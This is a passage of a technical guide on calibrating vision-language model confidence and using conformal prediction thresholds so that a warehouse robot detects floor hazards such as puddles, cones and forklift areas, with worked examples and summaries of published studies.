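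Repeated sampling also takes time. At the 4.1 seconds per image that Ravichandran and colleagues measured, ten samples in sequence take 41 seconds. Running them in parallel avoids the wait but multiplies the computing power needed.

Ashby, Nguyen and Luo, in *Uncertainty-Aware Large Language Models*, reviewed 106 studies of conformal prediction for language models, including some models that also take images. They found that, on average, scores computed from text alone had smaller coverage errors and smaller prediction sets than scores computed from logits, especially for open-ended answers. They had expected the text-only scores to be noisier. The 30 methods they compared covered varied tasks and datasets, so this result is a reason to try sampling but doesn't settle which score is better for a given robot.

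Sampling cannot detect an error that the model makes every time. If the VLM always mistakes the puddle for a shadow, it labels the floor clear in all ten samples.

### Agreement across prompts, views and models

Engineers can expose some of these repeated errors by rephrasing the prompt or comparing answers from two camera positions. A reflection on a polished floor shifts as the camera moves, while a puddle stays in place, so asking about a second image taken a metre further on is likely to reveal more than asking a tenth time about the first. Consecutive video frames are nearly identical, so agreement between the answers they produce is weak evidence that those answers are correct.

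Comparing only a model's top answers across views can miss a drop in its confidence. Sui, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing Corruption-Induced Reliability Failures in Vision-Language Models*, tested 13 VLMs on images with 19 types of corruption. Some models kept the same answer while its probability fell. If log-probabilities are available, engineers should also compare them across views.

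A team can also ask several different models and impose a constraint if any of them names the hazard. Suppose three models each miss 15% of hazards. If their misses are independent, all three miss a hazard with probability $0.15^3$, or about 0.3%. Now suppose instead that 10% of hazards are invisible to every model, such as clear water on dark concrete. Each model then misses a further 5% of hazards on its own, which is one in eighteen of the visible ones. The chance that all three miss is

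$$0.10+0.90\times\left(\tfrac{0.05}{0.90}\right)^3\approx 10.0\%.$$

The independence assumption understates the miss rate by a factor of about 30, and adding more models with the same blind spot would barely change the 10%.

VLMs' measured errors are far from independent. *Hidden Clones* (Bugaud, 2026) compared 17 VLMs from eight families on about 20,000 questions about everyday images. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 across families. In the example with the shared blind spot, the correlation is 0.63. Bugaud estimates that the 17 models carried about as much information as three independent ones.

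Still, all 17 models failed together on only 1.1% of the questions. A correlation of this size can arise when some questions are hard for most models but none is impossible for all of them. The 10% in the example is therefore pessimistic for a large and varied group of models, while the 0.3% is optimistic for any group. The correlation also depends on the test. *Vision Verification Enhanced Fusion of VLMs for Efficient Visual Reasoning* (2026) reports low correlations between models with different architectures on college-level questions, but *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) gives examples of three independently trained models ignoring the evidence in the image and confidently agreeing on the same wrong answer. A warehouse team can avoid these assumptions by counting how many labelled hazards all of its models miss.

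Combining models by accepting a hazard report from any of them increases false alarms. If each of the three models wrongly reports a hazard on 10% of clear floors, and these errors are independent, at least one of them does so on 27%. A majority vote would reduce that rate but would also discard a hazard that only one model reports. On 2.5% of Bugaud's questions, the most accurate single model was right and the vote was wrong.

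### A classifier on internal features

With an open-weight model, engineers can derive a confidence score from the model's internal activations instead of its answer. They run the VLM on labelled images, record the activations of one or more layers, and train a small classifier to predict from them whether a hazard is present. The classifier adds almost no running time, but it needs its own labelled training images, which engineers cannot reuse for calibration.

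*Encoded but Unused* (Veikherman, Ventura and colleagues, 2026) gives some reason to expect this to work. When a model answered wrongly, the researchers used small classifiers to check whether its layers contained the visual evidence for the right answer. They estimate that the evidence was present in 84.4% of a LLaVA model's errors and 70.0% of a Qwen model's, with conservative lower bounds of 77.5% and 61.0%. They tested object attributes such as colour, material and shape. Whether a floor is wet may be harder to recover, and no classifier can recover evidence that the model never encoded. A small classifier could also learn something particular to its training images, such as the lighting in one warehouse.

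### Measuring and correcting calibration

To measure calibration, engineers sort labelled cases into bins by confidence and compare each bin's average confidence with the share of its answers that are correct. A reliability diagram plots the second number against the first. Calibrated bins lie on the diagonal and overconfident ones fall below it. Expected calibration error (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number:

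$$\text{ECE}=\sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m)-\text{conf}(B_m)\big|,$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of cases in bin $m$, $N$ is the total number of cases, and acc and conf are the bin's accuracy and average confidence.

Suppose a VLM judges whether the floor is wet in ten images. It gives four answers with confidence 0.9, of which three are right, and six with confidence 0.8, of which four are right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are $0.90-0.75=0.15$ and $0.80-0.67=0.13$, so the ECE is $0.4\times0.15+0.6\times0.13=0.14$.

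The standard correction, temperature scaling, divides every logit by one number $T$ before the softmax. Engineers choose $T$ to fit labelled data, and a value above 1 flattens the probabilities. With two possible answers, $T=2$ replaces the odds with their square root. A confidence of 0.9 (odds of 9 to 1) becomes 0.75 (3 to 1), and a confidence of 0.8 (4 to 1) becomes 0.67 (2 to 1). The confidence in each bin now matches its accuracy, so the ECE is zero, but the VLM still gives the same three wrong answers.

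Ten cases are also far too few to measure calibration reliably. If the one wrong answer at 0.9 had been right, the model would have looked underconfident in that bin.

When there are only two possible answers, temperature scaling keeps every score in the same rank order across images, so it leaves the conformal sets unchanged. With three or more, it can reorder the scores and so change the sets. Suppose one image has 0.52 for "wet" and 0.16 for each of the other three labels, while another has 0.50 for "wet", 0.50 for "clear" and almost nothing for the rest. At $T=2$, the first image's score for "wet" drops to 0.38 while the second's stays at 0.50, which reverses their order.

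### What a poor score costs

The benchmark by Azad and colleagues shows how much the sets grow. They used six datasets of multiple-choice questions on science, mathematics, medicine and other academic subjects. They calibrated on half of each dataset and tested on the other half, with a coverage target of 90%. They compared three nonconformity scores. The first, used in the warehouse example, is one minus the probability of the answer. The second, the adaptive score, adds up the probabilities of the answer and every other answer at least as likely. They define the third, the margin score, as the gap between the two highest probabilities, but that formula gives every answer to a question the same score, so the set would contain all of them or none.

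These are some of the results for models with true token probabilities, averaged over the datasets and the three scores:

| Model | Accuracy | Coverage | Average set size |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3 8B | 56.8% | 92.3% | 3.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 VL 72B | 55.5% | 92.7% | 4.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.2% | 92.1% | 4.3 |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 32.4% | 90.9% | 4.9 |

Accuracy differs by 24 percentage points across the models, but coverage differs by less than two because larger sets offset the weakest model's errors. On the dataset with ten options per question, LLaVA 1.5 7B reached 91% coverage with an average of 9.1 answers per set, as many as a random score would need. Coverage fell below the target in some cases, with a low of 83.7% for one model on the mathematics dataset. Chance would not normally produce a shortfall that large with several hundred calibration questions, so the calibration and test halves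 may not have been exchangeable.

The choice of score also affected the size of the prediction sets. On the science questions, InternVL3 8B's sets averaged 1.0 answers with the simple score and 2.8 with the adaptive one. Much of the increase was unnecessary, because the adaptive score reached 98.8% coverage when the target was 90%.

Better calibration can make the prediction sets larger. Fillioux, Silva-Rodríguez and colleagues (2026) found this for adaptive methods applied to image classifiers, in *Are Foundation Models for Computer Vision Good Conformal Predictors?* This is probably because flattening the probabilities moves some of the total to unlikely answers, so the running sum includes more answers before it passes the threshold. Engineers who plan to use conformal prediction should therefore compare scores by the size of the resulting sets on tuning data, not by ECE.

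If the warehouse robot's scores for the four floor labels were independent noise, each label would appear in 90% of the prediction sets. The sets for 99.9% of clear aisles would then include at least one hazard label, so the robot would hardly move.

### Evidence from robot scenes

None of the benchmarks above contains physical hazards, and two recent robot studies focus on task completion instead. *VLAConf* (2026) uses internal features to predict whether a robot's task will succeed, and Chowdhury and Au had VLMs judge whether they could complete a manipulation task or should hand it to a person.

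*Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test. The study used 34,912 frames from 25 recordings of mobile robots, indoors and in outdoor crowds. Three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters labelled each situation safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. The study tested 96 configurations, varying the number of past frames and whether the model also received motion and laser data. About 4% of the frames were unsafe, and no configuration recognised more than 1.06% of those.

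Qwen had the best calibration overall, and its confidence was consistently higher when it was right. Yet when given 32 frames of images alone, it labelled none of the 1,419 unsafe frames as unsafe. ECE can miss this failure because it averages over all frames, and very few are unsafe. A low conformal threshold could still catch unsafe frames even if "unsafe" is never the top answer, but it could separate them from the other frames only if the model gave "unsafe" a higher probability in the unsafe ones.

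The models did better at warning ahead of time. One InternVL configuration labelled the situation "potentially unsafe" before 84 of the 86 unsafe events. But 51 of these warnings came too early to count as useful even under the most generous limit, and 15 came too late for the robot to stop.

InternVL's confidence was also unreliable. When it received 26 or more image frames and no other data, the correlation between its confidence and its accuracy was about −0.5, so its more confident answers were more often wrong. Adding the motion and laser data changed the correlation to about +0.1. Engineers therefore have to check a confidence score with the exact prompt and inputs that the robot will use.

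Farooq and colleagues defined unsafe frames by contact or by distance to a person or obstacle, mostly with thresholds of 35 to 60 centimetres. A laser scanner can measure that distance without a VLM. Their results provide little evidence of how well any of these scores would work for a wet floor or a coned-off aisle, the hazards the warehouse robot needs a VLM for.

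## Labelling calibration scenes and setting the threshold

A warehouse team has to label images from its own warehouse to learn how well its VLM recognises wet floors there, and it uses the same labels to set the conformal threshold. Suppose the team has a fixed list of three hazards: wet floor, coned-off area and forklift working area. A scene can contain several of these or none, so the earlier assumption that each image has one correct label no longer holds. The team therefore asks the VLM a separate yes-or-no question about each hazard and gets three probabilities, which don't have to add up to one.

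### The procedure in order

The engineers first freeze the predictor, including its decoding settings, such as how randomly it picks tokens and how many samples it draws. A vendor can update a hosted model without notice and change the scores, so the engineers should use a dated version if one is available.

Next the team samples scenes as the robot will meet them, from its own camera, on its normal routes and during every shift. A robot that films the same puddle for ten seconds produces hundreds of images but only one independent case, so the team should keep one randomly chosen frame per encounter. In *Localized Conformal Safety Monitoring with Vision-Language Models for Autonomous Driving*, Marques, Fang and colleagues (2026) had 40,455 frames from only 30 simulated traffic scenarios, and they acknowledge that the correlation between frames breaks exchangeability. They assigned each whole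 scenario to either the calibration set or the test set, so that no test frame had a near-duplicate in the calibration set.

The choice of images also can't depend on the VLM's answers. Labelling only the images in which the VLM gives some hazard a probability of at least 5%, to save work, would leave a puddle that it gave 2% out of the calibration set. The threshold would then be too low to catch similar puddles.

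Labellers record every listed hazard in each scene without seeing the VLM's answers. Where possible, they should inspect the floor in person, because they, like the VLM, may be unable to see clear water on dark concrete in a photograph. If they miss the water, they will label the scene as clear, and the VLM's failure to detect it won't be counted as an error.

Each true hazard gets a score of one minus the VLM's probability for it. If the VLM returned no usable answer, the score is infinite, as in Kim and colleagues. Leaving such cases out would weaken the guarantee. *Confident Object Detection via Conformal Prediction and Conformal Risk Control* (2023), a study of railway signalling, calibrates the margins around objects using only those the detector found. This corrects the outlines of detected objects but does not bound how many objects the detector misses.

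The threshold $\hat q$ is again the score in position $k=\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$, where $n$ is now the number of scored cases, not images. The robot imposes a constraint for every hazard with a probability of at least $1-\hat q$. Finally, the engineers run the frozen system on held-out scenes and count both misses and spurious constraints, because the threshold bounds only the misses.

### Counting hazards or counting scenes

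To bound the miss rate for one type of hazard, the engineers calibrate only on scenes that contain it. The target is

$$P(\text{constraint imposed}\mid\text{hazard present})\;\ge\;1-\alpha.$$

Luo, Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction*, used this approach to calibrate warning systems for drivers and for a robot that grasps objects. The approach does not use safe examples to set the threshold. In many of their tests the false alarm rate was below 1%, although their warnings relied on a simulator's predictions rather than on a VLM.

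A stricter target requires the robot to catch every hazard in a scene. The scene's score is then the largest score among its true hazards. Suppose the VLM gives 0.92 to a forklift working area and 0.31 to a wet floor in the same scene. The hazards score $1-0.92=0.08$ and $1-0.31=0.69$, so the scene scores 0.69. A threshold of 0.69 or more catches both hazards. With a threshold of 0.5, the robot avoids the forklift area but drives through the water, so the whole scene counts as a failure.

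Scenes without hazards stay out of this calibration set too, because they would count as successes at any threshold.

Pooling the hazards from all scenes into one list violates exchangeability because, as *Conformal confidence sets for biomedical image segmentation* (2024) points out, objects in the same image are dependent. In a warehouse, glare that hides a puddle may also hide the cones beside it. Scoring each scene as a whole avoids the problem, as does setting a separate threshold for each hazard type, because each scene then adds at most one score to each list.

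If the team wants a single threshold but also wants to count hazards, it can calibrate on one true hazard drawn at random from each hazardous scene. This bounds the average share of a scene's hazards that the robot misses. Conformal risk control can bound the same quantity without discarding any hazards, because it computes one loss per scene. *Conformal Object Detection by Sequential Risk Control* (Andéol, Mossina and colleagues, 2025) uses it to calibrate object detectors, with one loss per image.

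### How far one calibration set can mislead

Luo and colleagues show that 30 unsafe examples are enough to calibrate for a 5% miss rate. This guarantee is marginal, meaning that it holds on average over possible calibration sets, and the one set that a team draws can give lower coverage. Thirty examples are too few to establish with high confidence that a particular system misses less than 5% of hazards, because a system that misses 5% would still catch all 30 about 21% of the time.

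To see how much lower, replace each score with the share of future scores that fall below it. If the cases are independent and the scores continuous, these shares are uniform draws between 0 and 1. The threshold's long-run coverage is the $k$-th smallest of $n$ such draws, which Angelopoulos and colleagues give as the origin of its Beta distribution. The mean and variance are

$$ \text{mean}=\frac{k}{n+1},\qquad \text{variance}=\frac{k\,(n+1-k)}{(n+1)^2(n+2)}.$$

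For a target of 90%, the distribution gives these results:

| | 100 cases | 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Position of the threshold | 91st | 901st |
| Mean coverage | 90.1% | 90.0% |
| Standard deviation | 3.0 points | 0.9 points |
| Chance of coverage below 90% | 45% | 48% |
| Chance of coverage below 88% | 23% | 2% |
| Chance of coverage below 85% | 5.5% | under 0.01% |

More data makes a shortfall smaller but no less likely. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports the same pattern for predicted driving trajectories. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, split conformal prediction met its 90% target on average, but only 55.4% of individual splits reached 90%.

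A team that wants to be 90% sure of at least 90% coverage can use a higher threshold. With 100 cases, it sets the threshold at the 95th score instead of the 91st, which raises the average coverage to 94%. With 1,000 cases, it uses the 913th instead of the 901st, and the average rises only to 91.2%. The larger calibration set therefore gives the same assurance with fewer spurious constraints.

Every robot that uses an unlucky threshold has the same low coverage. Luo and colleagues raise a related concern about fleets, because their guarantee applies to each unsafe situation separately and failures may still come in clusters. Clustering matters little to a driver who rarely faces more than one such situation, but it matters more to a company with many vehicles. Luo and colleagues found that failures were not highly correlated on two real driving datasets.

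Coverage measured on held-back scenes varies even more, because the test set is also a random sample. *Universal distribution of the empirical coverage in split conformal prediction* (2023) shows that the number of covered cases follows a Beta-binomial distribution. With 100 calibration cases and 100 held-back hazards, the standard deviation of the measured coverage is 4.2 percentage points, so a result of 84% is within normal variation. With 1,000 of each, it is 1.3 points, and 84% would suggest a coding mistake or a difference between the two sets of scenes.

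Angelopoulos and Bates also suggest shuffling all the scored cases into new calibration and test sets at least 100 times and checking that the average coverage is close to the target. This can reveal errors in the code but not in the sampling, because shuffling makes the two sets exchangeable wherever the cases came from. To test the sampling, the team should hold back whole days of operation. If the team changes the prompt after seeing the result, it needs new scenes for both calibration and the next check.

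### How many labels a rare hazard needs

If hazards appear in 2% of frames, the team has to label about 5,000 frames to find 100 hazardous ones, and about 50,000 to find 1,000. At ten seconds per frame, labelling 50,000 frames takes about 139 hours. These figures assume that each frame shows a separate encounter.

Separate thresholds for each hazard type require more labelled scenes, but they keep a low miss rate on wet floors from hiding a high one on forklift areas. *Adaptive Bounding Box Uncertainties via Two-Step Conformal Prediction* (2024) calibrates each object class separately for the same reason.

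Suppose wet floors appear in 1.2% of frames, coned-off areas in 0.6% and forklift areas in 0.2%. Collecting 100 examples of each takes about 8,300, 16,700 and 50,000 frames respectively, so the rarest hazard determines how many frames the team needs. If the team also wants a separate threshold for forklift areas at blind corners, and these make up a tenth of forklift scenes, collecting 100 examples takes about 500,000 frames.

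Since clear frames don't affect these thresholds, the team can save labour by finding hazards from a source independent of the VLM, such as cleaning records. The recorded spills must still resemble the ones the robot will meet, and staff may report only large puddles, which are probably easier for the VLM to detect.

*Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* (2025) suggests when finer groups become worthwhile. In its test on online comments, two labels and eight demographic attributes defined 16 overlapping groups. With an average of 250 cases per group, calibrating by label alone brought group coverage closest to the target. The paper's method, which adjusts for all the groups, did best when the average was above 500.

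Marques and colleagues tested separate thresholds on a VLM that judges whether a car's planned path will end in a collision. Their full method also adapts the threshold to the scene. They use part of the calibration data to estimate a local threshold $\hat q_{\text{loc}}(x)$, giving more weight to frames similar to the new one, and the rest to compute a correction $\hat q_{\text{corr}}$ for each label. The final threshold is the sum of the two. With a 90% target, the results for their two models were:

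| Method | Unsafe frames flagged (Qwen / Cosmos) | Safe frames flagged (Qwen / Cosmos) |
|---|---|---|
| VLM's own answer | 4.6% / 39.1% | 0.3% / 1.9% |
| Correction shared by both labels | 70.9% / 66.7% | 15.4% / 11.9% |
| Separate thresholds, not adapted to the scene | 77.5% / 80.5% | 27.7% / 30.4% |
| Full method | 89.6% / 88.4% | 51.8% / 44.5% |

Separate thresholds should guarantee 90% even without the local adjustment, but they fell well short here because the frames were correlated and the test scenarios were new. The 89.6% isn't guaranteed either, for the same reason, and with only 30 scenarios, another selection could have given a noticeably different figure. A warehouse robot with this false alarm rate would brake for half of all clear aisles and do little useful work. These results also depended on a small classifier trained on the VLM's internal features. When the researchers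 used the VLM's token probabilities instead, the method flagged at least 95.6% of safe frames.

The team can also adapt the threshold using information from outside the VLM. *Context-Aware Conformal Prediction for VLM-Based Driving Scene QA* uses the car's planner, assuming that a scene is probably difficult if the planner is uncertain or keeps changing its planned path. The most successful version sets the threshold for a new question mainly from calibration questions with similar planner signals. The researchers tested the method with six VLMs on 16,655 question-and-answer pairs about driving scenes. When they sorted the questions into bands by the VLM's uncertainty, coverage in the worst-covered band improved for all six models, while the prediction sets grew only modestly. Coverage of the worst-covered group also rose on average across the models.

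These gains are evidence that planner signals identify some of the difficult scenes, but they aren't a guarantee for any group. A team that needs a fixed limit on missed forklift areas still has to collect enough forklift scenes.

### Who decides that a floor is too wet

Three inspectors will usually agree about a coned-off area but may disagree about a damp patch. If only one of them considers the patch too wet to drive through, a majority vote labels the scene clear, which removes it from a calibration set made up only of hazards. The wet floors that remain are the obvious ones, so the threshold may be too low for the doubtful ones.

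Stutz, Roy and colleagues (2023), in *Conformal prediction under ambiguous ground truth*, tested voted labels on the classification of skin conditions, about which dermatologists often disagree. When they calibrated on voted labels for 72% coverage, coverage of the experts' own annotations fell short by 10% on average. Their alternative draws several labels for each image at random, in proportion to the experts' opinions, so the damp patch would count as wet in a third of the draws. This method closed the gap in their experiment. The draws are not exchangeable with a new case, so the usual proof doesn't apply, but Stutz and colleagues prove separate guarantees for the method.

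When inspectors disagree about a label, the coverage guarantee therefore applies to their opinions. With labels drawn this way, a 90% target for wet floors means that when a randomly chosen inspector would call a floor too wet, the robot imposes a constraint at least 90% of the time. The target does not guarantee the same rate on floors where the wheels would actually slip. *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2024) argues that no better guarantee is possible when labels come from annotators, because nobody observes the truth directly.

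*Conformalized Credal Set Predictors* (2024) gives a slightly more optimistic argument. Noisy labels tend to make prediction sets larger, so in practice the sets may also cover the truth, although proving this requires a limit on the noise. The argument fails if all the inspectors overlook the same clear water, because those scenes never enter the calibration set and so cannot raise the threshold.

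A team can also replace the vote with a more cautious rule. Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Sample-Efficient Generative Conformal Prediction*, use two datasets in which ten people answered each question about a photograph. An answer counts as correct in one dataset if at least three people gave it, and in the other if at least one person did. Under the second rule, a floor counts as wet if any inspector says so, which protects against missed hazards but lets one very cautious inspector set the standard for the whole site. Whoever is responsible for safety at the warehouse should choose the rule before anyone computes a score, because otherwise the engineers could pick the rule that gives the most convenient threshold. A physical definition, such as standing water more than ten centimetres across, would prevent many disputes.

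### Learning from a supervisor's stops

Supervisors can supply labels by stopping the robot when it does something unsafe, without needing a list of hazards. *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (Feldman, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) uses a few dozen such stops to estimate a region of unsafe states.

A person watches recorded or simulated runs and stops each one at the first unsafe moment. This gives $N$ error states $x_1,\dots,x_N$, one from each stopped run. For each error state, the method computes the distance to the nearest other error state. It sorts these $N$ distances and takes as its radius $r$ the one in position $\lceil (N+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$. With 30 stops and $\alpha=0.1$, this is the 28th smallest. The suspected unsafe region contains every state within that distance of an error state:

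$$C=\bigcup_{i=1}^{N}\{x: d(x_i,x)\le r\}.$$

If the stopped runs are independent and come from the same conditions as future ones, the next error state lies in $C$ with probability at least $1-\alpha$. Feldman and colleagues prove that the same stops can both define the region and calibrate it, so the method doesn't need a separate calibration set. The smallest error rate it can guarantee is $1/(N+1)$, or 3.2% with 30 stops. Feldman and colleagues also use a version that subtracts the distance to the nearest known safe state to reduce false alarms.

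A system that alerts whenever the robot enters $C$ then fails to alert in at most a fraction $\alpha$ of the runs that a person would have stopped. If a fraction $\beta$ of all runs become unsafe, at most a fraction $\alpha\beta$ of all runs become unsafe without an alert.

They tested the method on a simulated four-rotor drone whose controller did not know where the obstacles were, so it collided in 52% of runs. They used 25 unsafe runs to build the region. With $\alpha=0.2$ and the drone halting at each alert, it had no collisions in 50 test runs. They then had the drone steer back towards a previously safe path, instead of halting, whenever its plan entered the region. With $\alpha=0.1$, it collided in 14% of 50 runs. This is higher than $\alpha\beta$, which is 5.2%, but $\alpha\beta$ is the expected rate only if steering back always works. In a larger series of 500 runs per setting, the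 collision rate came close to $\alpha\beta$.

When the region was simply made off-limits to the original controller, the drone still collided in 32% of runs. It avoided the places where it had failed before but hit the corners of obstacles instead. The stops reflect the unmodified robot's errors, so the guarantee no longer applies once a constraint changes where the robot goes. A warehouse team that used $C$ as a keep-out region in its safety filter would face the same problem.

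The method also worked with images. One of the researchers watched 200 simulated flights towards a gate and stopped 45 that seemed likely to miss it. Over 20 random splits of these flights, the average miss rate stayed below the chosen $\alpha$. For a test on a real drone, a researcher reviewed 100 simulated flights, flagged 52 as unsafe, and set $\alpha=0.096$ to aim for 5% unsafe runs. In 30 real flights, the drone flew higher over a table and no longer went through a ladder, but that is too few flights to confirm a 5% rate.

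Feldman and colleagues also suggest a test for supervisors with different standards. The team builds one region from each supervisor's stops and checks what share of the other's stops it contains. If both shares are close to $1-\alpha$, the team can pool the data. Otherwise, it can keep both regions and have the robot respond to either, which satisfies both supervisors but produces more alerts.

The method assumes that the set of unsafe states doesn't change, but puddles dry up and new ones form. If the warehouse robot's state were only its position on the floor, $C$ would mark where puddles used to be. The team would have to measure distance between features of the camera images, so that a new puddle that looks like the old ones counts as close to them. The team would also have to learn those features without using the stopped states, or the coverage guarantee would not hold.

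## When the model proposes its own list of constraints

A fixed list of three hazards leaves out the open floor hatch. The engineers can let the VLM write its own list of constraints, as CORE does, so that the list might include the hatch. The constraints that the VLM proposes for a scene form the candidate pool, and a conformal threshold determines which of them the robot imposes.

As with the fixed labels, no threshold can recover a hazard that isn't among the candidates, so the candidate pool puts an upper limit on coverage. If the pool is complete in 94% of hazardous scenes, the robot can catch every hazard in at most 94% of them.

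### Failure to generate and failure to select

Researchers have mostly studied this problem in language models that answer open-ended questions. Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *MiRD*, sample $M$ answers to each question and then use a threshold to remove the doubtful ones. Let $Z=1$ if none of the $M$ answers is acceptable, and let $R=1$ if the final set contains no acceptable answer. Since the final set is part of the pool, $Z=1$ forces $R=1$, and the total error splits into two parts:

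$$P(R=1)=P(Z=1)+P(Z=0)\,P(R=1\mid Z=0).$$

The first term is the probability of failing to generate an acceptable answer. The second is the probability of generating one and then discarding it.

To bound the first term, suppose that $N$ calibration questions and one new question are exchangeable. Their $N+1$ values of $Z$ then have the same expectation, so the new question's failure probability equals the expected share of failures among all $N+1$. Nobody knows the new outcome, but it can add at most one failure. If $F$ is the number of failures among the calibration questions,

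$$P(Z_{N+1}=1)\;\le\;E\!\left[\frac{F+1}{N+1}\right].$$

The same argument applies to scenes. If the VLM's pool is incomplete in 6 of 100 hazardous scenes, the estimate is 7/101, or 6.9%. The team cannot certify a 5% total miss rate this way, even if the robot imposes every proposed constraint. A 10% target allows a selection error of about 3.3% in scenes with a complete pool.

Like marginal coverage, this bound holds only on average over calibration sets. A team that wants 95% confidence about its own VLM can use the Clopper-Pearson bound, a standard upper limit on a proportion, which gives 11.5% here. Hu and colleagues present their bound as much tighter than Clopper-Pearson, but it is tighter partly because its guarantee is weaker.

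### What more samples achieve

They tested eight language models on three sets of questions, and all eight were tested on TriviaQA. The table shows how often two of the models produced no acceptable answer on TriviaQA. An answer was acceptable if its similarity to the reference answer exceeded a cutoff, or if a second model judged that one entailed the other without contradiction.

| Model and matching rule | 5 samples | 10 samples | 15 samples | 20 samples |
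|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 8B, similarity above 0.5 | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| LLaMA 8B, similarity above 0.7 | 13.5% | 10.1% | 8.6% | 7.6% |
| LLaMA 8B, entailment | 17.8% | 13.8% | 12.0% | 10.7% |
| LLaMA 70B, entailment | 6.9% | 5.6% | 4.8% | 4.5% |

If every question were equally hard, the 17.8% failure rate at five samples would fall to 0.1% at twenty, because $0.178^4\approx0.001$. It fell only to 10.7%, so there must be many questions that the model almost never answers correctly. Switching to the larger model helped more than quadrupling the number of samples.

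The matching rule had an even larger effect. With five samples, changing the similarity cutoff raised the 8B model's failure rate from 1.1% to 13.5%. A warehouse team faces a similar choice when the VLM writes "slippery surface near the shelf" and the label is "puddle". If the team compares the wording, it could count a useless constraint as a match. A safer rule is to count a proposal as a match only if its region would keep the robot out of the water.

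The measured failure rates stayed below the bound throughout, but Hu and colleagues averaged them over 500 random splits of the same questions, so the results cannot show whether the bound would hold for questions from another source.

The ceiling on coverage can be far below the usual targets. In *Matchability-Aware Conformal Prediction for Open-Ended Language Model Generation*, Azizi (2026) calls the share of questions whose reference answer appears in the pool "matchability". Azizi tested three models with 4 to 9 billion parameters on six datasets, sampling 50 answers per question. Matchability ranged from 20.7% to 100% and was below 90% in 16 of the 18 model-dataset combinations, so 90% coverage was impossible in those 16.

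In most combinations, the prediction sets' coverage equaled the match rate, so the sets missed a correct answer only when the model had never generated it. Over all the questions, the match rate rose slightly with model size, from 61.1% for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model to 66.0% for one with 32 billion. These were text questions with short answers, so the rates cannot be applied to warehouse hazards, and the team has to measure its own.

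### Setting a threshold below the ceiling

An earlier method, from *Conformal Language Modeling* (Quach, Fisch and colleagues, 2023), calibrates when to stop sampling. It draws answers one at a time and discards any that are too similar to an earlier answer or whose estimated quality is too low. It stops when a confidence score for the whole set is high enough or when it reaches a cap, set at 20 samples in the paper's experiments. The method uses Learn then Test to choose the similarity, quality and confidence thresholds together.

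In a simplified case where each sample is right with known probability $p$, the procedure would need $\lceil \ln\epsilon/\ln(1-p)\rceil$ samples for an error rate of $\epsilon$. For $p=0.3$ and $\epsilon=5\%$, that is nine samples. In practice $p$ is unknown and varies between questions, so the stopping rule has to be calibrated. If the cap on samples is too low to reach the target error rate, no setting passes the test and the method returns nothing.

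Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Valued Prediction for Large Language Models with Feasibility-Aware Coverage Guarantees*, fix the number of samples and estimate the lowest achievable error rate before setting a threshold. They then count failures from incomplete pools together with failures caused by the threshold, and choose the smallest prediction sets for which (failures + 1)/(n + 1) is at most the target error rate, where $n$ is the number of calibration cases. With 100 calibration scenes and a 10% target, this allows nine failures. If incomplete pools cause six, the threshold can cause up to three more.

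The paper's formula for the lowest achievable error rate omits the "+1" that its threshold rule requires. For six failures in 100 questions, the formula gives 5.9%, but no threshold meets a target below 6.9%. The difference is negligible with the thousands of questions in the paper's experiments. Across six datasets and five models, coverage typically fell short when the target error rate was below the lowest achievable rate and generally met the target when it was above.

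MiRD is less efficient in this example because it counts the six failures twice. It uses all 100 cases to set the selection threshold and, with the score in its experiments, gives each failed case the worst possible score of 1. A 3.3% selection error puts the threshold at the 98th-lowest score, but only 94 scores are below 1, so the threshold is 1 and the method keeps the entire pool. Separating the two failure rates still helps engineers see whether to improve the VLM's proposals or the scores used to select among them.

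MiRD's selection guarantee also rests on a questionable assumption. For calibration questions, Hu and colleagues score the reference answer, but for a new question, the relevant score is that of the most confident acceptable answer the model generated. Their proof assumes that these scores are exchangeable whenever the new question has an acceptable answer in its pool. This doesn't follow from the exchangeability of the questions.

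The assumption is false for Hu and colleagues' own score whenever some calibration questions fail. The score is one minus the share of samples that agree with an answer, so a reference answer that matches no sample scores 1. A generated answer always scores less than 1 because it agrees at least with itself. The mismatch is harmless here because the extra scores of 1 can only raise the threshold and enlarge the sets. Hu and colleagues give this as a second argument for their guarantee, and it is more convincing than the first.

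A different score could make the mismatch dangerous. Suppose a VLM gives a labeller's phrase, "standing water", a much higher probability than its own phrase, "shiny patch on the concrete". A threshold calibrated on the labeller's phrases would be too strict and could discard the VLM's correct proposal. Hu and colleagues suggest comparing the two scores on calibration cases where generation succeeded. For a robot, it is simpler to score the VLM's own matching proposal and give the case an infinite score if no proposal matches.

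### A question needs one answer, a scene needs every hazard

In question answering, generation fails only if every sampled answer is unacceptable. A robot needs every hazard, so one omission is enough for failure. If $H$ is the set of real hazards in a scene and $G$ is the set of hazards for which the pool contains a matching constraint, the failure event is

$$Z_{\text{scene}}=1\quad\text{if some } h\in H \text{ is not in } G.$$

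Suppose the VLM proposes each of three hazards with probability 95%, independently. The pool will then lack at least one hazard in 14.3% of such scenes. A question with three acceptable answers, each generated with the same probability, would fail only if all three were missing, which happens about 0.01% of the time. The bound still applies to scenes if $F$ counts every scene with at least one hazard missing from the pool.

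Combining the lists from several samples makes the pool more complete. If the puddle appears in 30% of the VLM's lists, the probability that it is missing from every list is 17% with five lists and 3% with ten. A hazard that rarely appears can still be missing from all of them. The combined list can also be complete when no single list is, for example when one contains the cones and the forklift area and another contains only the puddle.

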